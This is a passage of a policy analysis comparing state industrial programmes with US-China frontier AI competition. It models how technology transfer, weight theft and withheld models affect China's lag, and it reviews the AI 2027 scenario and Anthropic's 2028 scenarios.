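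Other countries invented the electric car and the lithium-ion battery, but in 2009 no country had replaced petrol cars with electric ones, and most large carmakers were in no hurry to. The Chinese government backed battery, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and battery cars became the most successful of the three. It had less success in choosing between types of battery. From 2017 its subsidies rewarded batteries that stored more energy per kilogram, which favoured nickel-based ones. Cheaper iron-based batteries lost ground, but companies kept improving them, and they became the main type in China as the subsidies shrank.

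It is uncertain how China's electric car industry would have developed without subsidies. BYD was already a large maker of phone batteries before they began, and Tesla would have created demand for electric cars anyway. But buyers were scarce when batteries were expensive, and the subsidies let Chinese companies produce in quantity years before they could have done so at market prices. The state very probably sped up the industry's development, but it is much harder to say by how many years, or whether the gain was worth the cost.

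The C919 is a passenger jet for about 160 people, meant to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. The state founded its maker, COMAC, in 2008 and planned the first deliveries for 2016, but the aircraft did not enter service until 2023. Its engines come from a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran, and Western companies supply many of its other important systems. In 2025 the American government suspended exports of the engines for several weeks. Kennedy estimated that COMAC had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state support by 2020. Without the state there would be no C919, but state support has not given China an independent aircraft industry.

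### Catching up and choosing the next technology

The table sorts the cases by the two proposed conditions for success.

| Programme | Had others shown the way? | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese chips (VLSI) | Yes | Five rivals sharing a laboratory | World lead in memory chips, state's part uncertain |
| Fifth Generation | No | One central institute | Working prototypes, few users |
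| South Korean heavy industry | Yes | A few conglomerates, selling abroad | Output grew over 100% more than in other industries |
| Strategic Computing | No | Many contractors, one customer | Missed its main goals |
| Chinese ships | Yes | Very many shipyards | Larger market share, low return |
| Chinese electric cars | In part | Many carmakers | World lead, size of the state's effect unknown |
| C919 | Yes | One state company | In service late, with foreign engines |

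Japan's later history supports the idea that states are better at catching up than at leading. Once its companies led in memory chips, they had nobody to follow. Sigurdson writes that they wrongly assumed new kinds of chip would simply develop out of memory, and American companies regained the lead. In the 1990s, Japan had a consortium whose work included printing circuits with X-rays. The American National Academies count 246 patent applications from its projects but say they received little appreciation, and chipmakers never adopted X-ray printing for mass production. According to Watkins's notes, Japan also spent two decades on analogue high-definition television shortly before digital television made it obsolete.

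Knowing that a technology works doesn't guarantee that a state programme will succeed in developing it. Airbus and Boeing had been building comparable aircraft for decades when COMAC began. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur note in *Industrial Policy* that Europe, Japan, South Korea and China all had national shipbuilding programmes, and that some of these disappointed even when judged only by growth. Lane cites Beason and Weinstein, who found no positive link between Japanese industrial policy and the development of the industries it supported.

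States have sometimes chosen the next technology well, as with electric cars and the early internet. In both cases the choice was broad, and companies or researchers could work out the details and change them later. Japan's Fifth Generation researchers, by contrast, committed to one way of programming before anyone knew whether it would be useful. The rule also looks more reliable in hindsight than it is. Korean steel seems an obvious choice now because Korea succeeded, but the World Bank's experts thought otherwise in 1969.

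### Competition

Electric cars are the best evidence that competition helps state programmes. Carmakers that chose the wrong battery or built dull cars lost customers to others, and the state didn't have to know in advance which would win. COMAC had no domestic rival, but its trouble may have more to do with how hard airliners are to build. Airbus was also a single company with heavy state support, and it caught up with Boeing. Unlike COMAC, though, Airbus could draw on experienced aircraft and engine makers from the start.

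The other cases fit less well. Strategic Computing involved many companies, but they competed for DARPA contracts rather than for customers who could buy something else. Chinese shipbuilding had too many firms, and subsidies kept weak ones going. Barwick and colleagues note that the Korean drive, by contrast, helped a few conglomerates dominate. Those companies had to sell on the world market, where the Korean state could not make anyone buy from them.

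How a state treats companies that do badly may therefore matter more than how many companies there are. Barwick and colleagues cite the economist Dani Rodrik's observation that successful East Asian programmes often tied support to performance, while less successful Latin American ones had no way to drop companies that failed. In Chinese shipbuilding, returns improved after the government limited support to a "White List" of approved yards, although the list still favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones. This revised rule fits the cases better than counting firms does, but it was drawn from those same cases, so they can't also be used to test it.

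Xia (2026) argues more broadly in *Why China Succeeds* that the Communist Party's institutional capability, more than any single policy, has been decisive in China's development. This may help explain why China can attempt such large programmes, but it can't explain why electric cars did so much better than airliners, because the same party ran both programmes.

### Where frontier AI fits

Chinese developers have mostly been catching up along a known path. When an American company releases a better model, Chinese developers learn that such a model is possible and often roughly how it works. Japan's chip companies were in the same position in 1976, and by the first rule, state support should help.

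The objection is that developers can see only a short way ahead in AI, whereas Okuyama could list four generations of memory chip over 12 years. A Chinese developer seven months behind the frontier learns what it looks like only seven months before reaching the same point, while a government needs years to design a programme and spend the money. China's 2017 plan set targets for 2030 but did not mention language models. Since 2020 the city of Beijing has also backed the general AI institute of Song-Chun Zhu, who argues that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence and that machines should learn from much less data. If he is right, Beijing will have chosen the next technology before the market did, but if he is wrong, the institute may come to resemble the Fifth Generation project.

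Much of the disagreement is about whether better models come mainly from more compute or from new ideas. A government can plan years ahead for compute, because developers will need chips and power stations whatever the next model looks like, but it can do little to plan for new ideas. Reasoning models were a new idea in 2024, but they also needed a great deal of compute, and developers have needed both at every stage so far.

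The state's clearest opportunity is therefore in chips, where Western and Taiwanese companies have shown what is possible. But Japan's VLSI project could buy the most advanced American equipment, and by one estimate that Sigurdson cites, it spent between a quarter and a third of its money on it. Export controls deny Chinese chipmakers the equivalent machines. Their position is closer to COMAC's, though COMAC can usually buy the foreign parts it needs.

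Competition in frontier AI resembles competition in electric cars. Seven strong developers and many weaker ones compete for the same customers, cut prices and copy one another's improvements. None of the seven is a state company that officials would find hard to abandon.

Some analysts would still call this wasteful, because chips are scarce and seven companies that each train a similar model use seven times the compute of one. Shipbuilding also had large economies of scale, and support for new shipyards was the state's least effective spending on the industry. City vouchers and funds for AI start-ups resemble that support. Concentrating chips on a few developers would resemble the White List. It would help only if officials picked the right developers, and a list drawn up in 2022 could not have included DeepSeek, which did not yet exist.

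Duplication is probably less wasteful in AI than in shipbuilding, because Chinese AI developers learn from one another through the methods and model weights they publish. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that one shipyard's experience made others more productive, whereas Lane's results are consistent with this kind of learning in Korea's targeted industries. The advantage in AI would shrink if the companies became more secretive as they caught up, or if the state stopped them from sharing their best work outside China.

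## Models and forecasts of stolen weights and national projects

As far as the public knows, nobody has stolen a frontier model's weights, and no country has merged its AI developers into one project. Analysts must therefore use models and scenarios to estimate the effect of either. The simplest model of catching up needs only two numbers, but nobody has measured them for AI.

### A simple model of catching up

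Economists have long used equations in which a country gains more from foreign technology the further behind it is. In Nelson and Phelps (1965), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, the rate at which the gap closes also depends on how educated the follower's people are. An equation of this kind for AI, meant only as an illustration, is

change in lag per month = 1 − r − sL

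where L is the lag in months. Each month the frontier advances by one month's worth of progress, the follower advances by its own pace r, and transfer closes a share s of the remaining lag. A follower far behind has a lot to copy, so transfer more than makes up for its slowness. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy. The lag stops changing when the two effects cancel out, at

(1 − r) / s

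| Own pace (r) | Share of lag closed each month (s) | Lag settles at | Growth of lag per year if all transfer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.70 | 0.025 | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.94 | 0.01 | 6 months | 0.7 months |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 6 months | 7.2 months |

A follower's lag can hold steady at six months whether its own pace is 0.4, 0.7 or 0.94 times the leader's. In the first year without transfer, however, the lag would grow by 7.2 months at the slowest of these paces and by 0.7 months at the fastest.

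Suppose a follower with r = 0.7 and s = 0.05 steals a model and cuts its lag from six months to one. After t months the lag is

6 − 5e^(−0.05t)

or 3.3 months after one year and 4.5 after two. The gain fades because the follower is still slower than the leader and now has less to copy. A steady flow of technology can hold the lag constant indefinitely, but it can't put the follower ahead. Even with r = 1, the lag only shrinks towards zero, so overtaking requires an own pace above the frontier's. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion without a formula, but added that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later.

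Restrictions on transfer also take time to work. Halving s eventually doubles the lag, but after a year the lag has grown only from six months to 7.6 months.

A government that wants to shorten the lag can increase transfer or raise its developers' own pace. Either doubling s to 0.10 or raising r to 0.85 eventually brings the lag to three months, but more transfer shortens it faster, to 3.9 months after a year, compared with 4.6 for a higher own pace. The economist Nancy Stokey found a similar advantage in a model of whole economies, where policies that brought in foreign technology accelerated growth much more than subsidies for education and skills. In her model, a country that reversed such a policy suffered a "lost decade". After such a reversal, the lag grows more slowly if developers' own pace is higher.

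The formula may overstate how well followers that are far behind can catch up. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) tested a version in which a country with too little capital can grow more slowly than the leader, and found that it fitted data on countries from 1960 to 1995 better. Similarly, in the East German results, stolen information did little for the industries furthest behind. If transfer in AI weakened as the lag grew and stopped at 40 months (an invented figure), the follower with r = 0.7 and s = 0.05 would settle at a lag of about seven months. If it ever fell more than 33 months behind, it would never recover, though no measured Chinese lag has come near that.

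The formula also includes no delay for transfer. Epoch AI notes that a developer who understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Stolen weights need no training run, so they could reduce the lag more than a stolen method would, at least for a while.

### A merged Chinese project in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses human ability by the end of 2027. It centres on two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is unlikely.

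In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and is six months behind. Its leader then decides to merge the country's AI research. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by the scenario's authors, defends these assumptions. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, with each country's chips divided among many companies. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world total. A Chinese national project could pool 10%, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20%. The paper forecasts that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, even with stolen weights and algorithmic secrets.

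If compute doubles every nine months and accounts for half of all progress, as assumed earlier for smuggled chips, going from 1% to 10% of the world's compute is worth about 15 months of progress. That is more than any estimate of what distillation saves. It is surely too high, because a merged project would have to combine different makes of chip in different places and keep serving the original companies' customers, and it would end competition between Chinese developers. On the same assumptions, a project with 10% of the world's compute would trail one with 15 to 20% by roughly 2.5 to 4.5 months, which is close to the forecast gap.

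### The theft and its effects

In the scenario, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. OpenBrain notices and tightens its security, so the agents can't easily repeat the theft.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the reasons for expecting such a theft to succeed. Dean uses a RAND scale on which a company at level 3 can resist criminal groups and disgruntled insiders, and one at level 5 can resist a top-priority operation by a leading state with a budget of up to $1 billion. He expected OpenBrain to be at level 3 at the time of the theft. He also polled people at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry more about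 theft than other specialists do, and their agreement doesn't show how much a stolen model would help.

Algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal. Dean assumes that a thief needs about a kilobyte a month of the most valuable secrets, compared with two terabytes for a model. He calls this a millionfold difference, but by his figures it is two billionfold. Around 1,000 employees would know such secrets, and he assumes that five of them (0.5%) pass the secrets to China. He bases that rate roughly on the number of spies on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme.

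By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind but advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. AI has made DeepCent's research on algorithms ten times as fast as people alone could manage, and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. The scenario attributes half of normal progress to algorithms and half to growth in compute, which AI does not yet speed up. The total pace is therefore

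½ + ½ × 10 = 5.5 times normal for DeepCent
½ + ½ × 25 = 13 times normal for OpenBrain

so DeepCent's own pace is 0.42. As in the simple model, the theft brings China closer for a time, but the lag should then grow again.

A two-month lag would also represent far more progress than it does today. OpenBrain's pace rises from 5.5 to 13 times normal between June and August 2027, so it makes between 11 and 26 months of ordinary progress in those two months.

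### How the scenario has held up

The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates more than once. It had named 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, not the middle of its range, and Lifland's median for AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding was 2030. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90%. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had predicted later dates from the start, notes that the project moved towards its dates during 2025 and back towards earlier ones in 2026.

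Their assumptions about China have a mixed record. In the August update they judged the six-month lag "basically right". This only weakly supports the rest of the scenario, because the average lag was already about that long when they wrote it. They also found no sign that China had merged its developers or made acquiring compute an overriding priority, though they said they are not experts on China. They doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached level 3 on RAND's scale, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026. A theft might therefore be easier than they had assumed, but there is no sign of the merged project that was supposed to make good use of the stolen model.

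### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the United States tightens controls on chips and chipmaking machines, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models and promotes its own AI abroad. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States does not act, and Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier by using American chips, distilling American models and using those models to help with their research.

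The paper gives no calculation for its 12 to 24 months, but the simple model shows roughly what such a lag would require. A follower whose own pace is 0.7, and who was six months behind in May 2026 and then lost all transfer, would be about 15 months behind at the end of 2028. For a lag of 24 months, its own pace would have to be 0.43. Some transfer would continue, because learning from papers and open models is legal. If half of it continued (s = 0.025), the follower's own pace would have to fall to 0.57 for a lag of 12 months and to almost zero for 24.

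Tighter chip controls would slow China's own progress as well as technology transfer from abroad, so a US lead of 12 months is conceivable. A lead of 24 months by 2028 is hard to explain unless something else also widens the gap, and Anthropic suggests that AI research itself will. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, and Anthropic argues that this advantage will compound as models do more of the research. It cites a study estimating that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

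Anthropic would benefit commercially from the measures it recommends. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's beliefs to religious dogma and accuses it of refusing to consider contrary evidence. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic's paper does respond to the objection that scarcity forces Chinese developers to innovate. It argues that their innovations have so far not made up for the shortage of compute. But the paper gives its most precise number for the outcome that Anthropic wants, and readers have no way to check it.

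### When AI does AI research

The simple model assumes that a follower's own pace is fixed. A stolen AI system that can do AI research could increase that pace, and the theft would then have a lasting effect.

Suppose the leader builds a model that triples the speed of its research on algorithms, as Agent-2 does in AI 2027. If algorithms account for half of progress, the leader's total pace doubles, and a follower that was moving at 0.7 of the leader's speed falls to 0.35. If the follower steals the model and gets the full benefit, it returns to 0.7. If a compute shortage means its algorithm research only doubles in speed, it reaches 0.53. The theft helps the follower a lot in both cases, but it is still slower than the leader. Its relative pace will fall again when the leader builds a better research model, unless it steals that one too.

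The follower's compute determines how many copies of the stolen model it can run. In AI 2027, though, running copies takes less compute than testing their ideas. In June 2027 OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 AI researchers and 25% on experiments. A project with half as much compute could run as many copies by spending 12% of it on them, but it could not run as many experiments. AI 2027 therefore expects compute to hold DeepCent back even after the theft.

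Extra researchers also bring diminishing returns. In *Why America Wins*, 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, speed up progress by a factor of only 25, because they have to wait for experiments. If every doubling of their number had the same proportional effect, a thief with half as many AI researchers as the leader would progress only about 28% more slowly, provided it had enough compute for experiments. The shortage of chips for running a stolen model may therefore matter less than the shortage of chips for experiments.

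The authors, however, conclude from the same figures that having two to four times as many talented people as the United States would hardly help China. Their numbers don't support this well. If each doubling of the number of researchers had the same effect, two to four times as many would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The true gain would be smaller, because part of the 25-fold increase comes from the AI researchers' higher quality, but it could still offset much of the compute deficit that the authors consider decisive.

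Epoch AI thinks using AI to do AI research could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, because the companies with the most chips can run more copies of the best AI systems as researchers. In April 2026 it described the benefit so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". If the large speed-ups arrive only in the 2030s, the AI Futures Project expects China to be in a strong position, because by then it may be making large numbers of its own chips.

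### Models that developers keep to themselves

A Chinese company can't distil a model that it has no access to. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and in AI 2027 OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research. Suppose American companies withhold each model for w months and followers can learn only from released ones. The equation becomes

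change in lag per month = 1 − r − s(L − w)

and the lag settles at (1 − r)/s + w. With w at three months, r at 0.7 and s at 0.05, the true lag rises from six months to nine. Comparisons of released models would still show six, so the public would not see the change.

Withholding a model leaves the other routes open and makes its weights more valuable to a thief, because stealing them becomes the only way to get the model's capabilities. A thief would also get the word probabilities and hidden reasoning that distillation through a commercial service doesn't capture.

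Companies also lose revenue when they withhold a model, and withholding it achieves little if a rival releases one nearly as good. In the scenario, OpenBrain gives up part of its secrecy in July 2027, when other American companies begin to catch up, by releasing a smaller version called Agent-3-mini. Chinese developers could distil that version, though it is weaker than the model OpenBrain uses internally.

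### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

The scenario's starting conditions are its best-supported part. On the earlier estimates of chip supply, Chinese companies have about 15% of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, or 10% excluding the chips they rent abroad. The scenario's figure of 12% is reasonable because it lies between the two.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are much less certain. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study which found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR believes this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which may be too optimistic. Both figures describe how fast people work, not the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on experiments and compute.

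Kokotajlo's simplest forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up programming today. He assumes that AI currently doubles programming speed and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. On these figures, the speed-up reaches 20 in spring 2028, when he expects a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Starting from METR's lowest figure would delay this until 2030. Starting from the Anthropic survey, with the gain doubling every three and a half months, would bring it forward to spring 2027. A model stolen in 2027 could therefore be close to an automated programmer or several years short of one.

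Nobody has measured r or s for Chinese AI. An analyst could in principle plot the monthly change in the lag against the lag itself and estimate s from the slope and r from the intercept, but the plot would mostly reflect when Chinese models were released. The nearest historical figure comes from East Germany, where industries lost about half of a productivity gain in three years. This corresponds to an s of about 0.02, compared with 0.05 in the illustration. However, computers and chemicals in the 1980s are a poor guide to language models.

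The restrictions of autumn 2026 could provide better data, though probably not soon. If they halved s, the lag would grow by only 1.6 months in the first year, which is less than the difference between two benchmarks' estimates of Kimi K3's lag. Forecasts of capability are easier to check. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027, and Kimi K3 had already scored 158 in July 2026. But even a score of 160 would not show how much of the progress was China's own and how much came from transfer.
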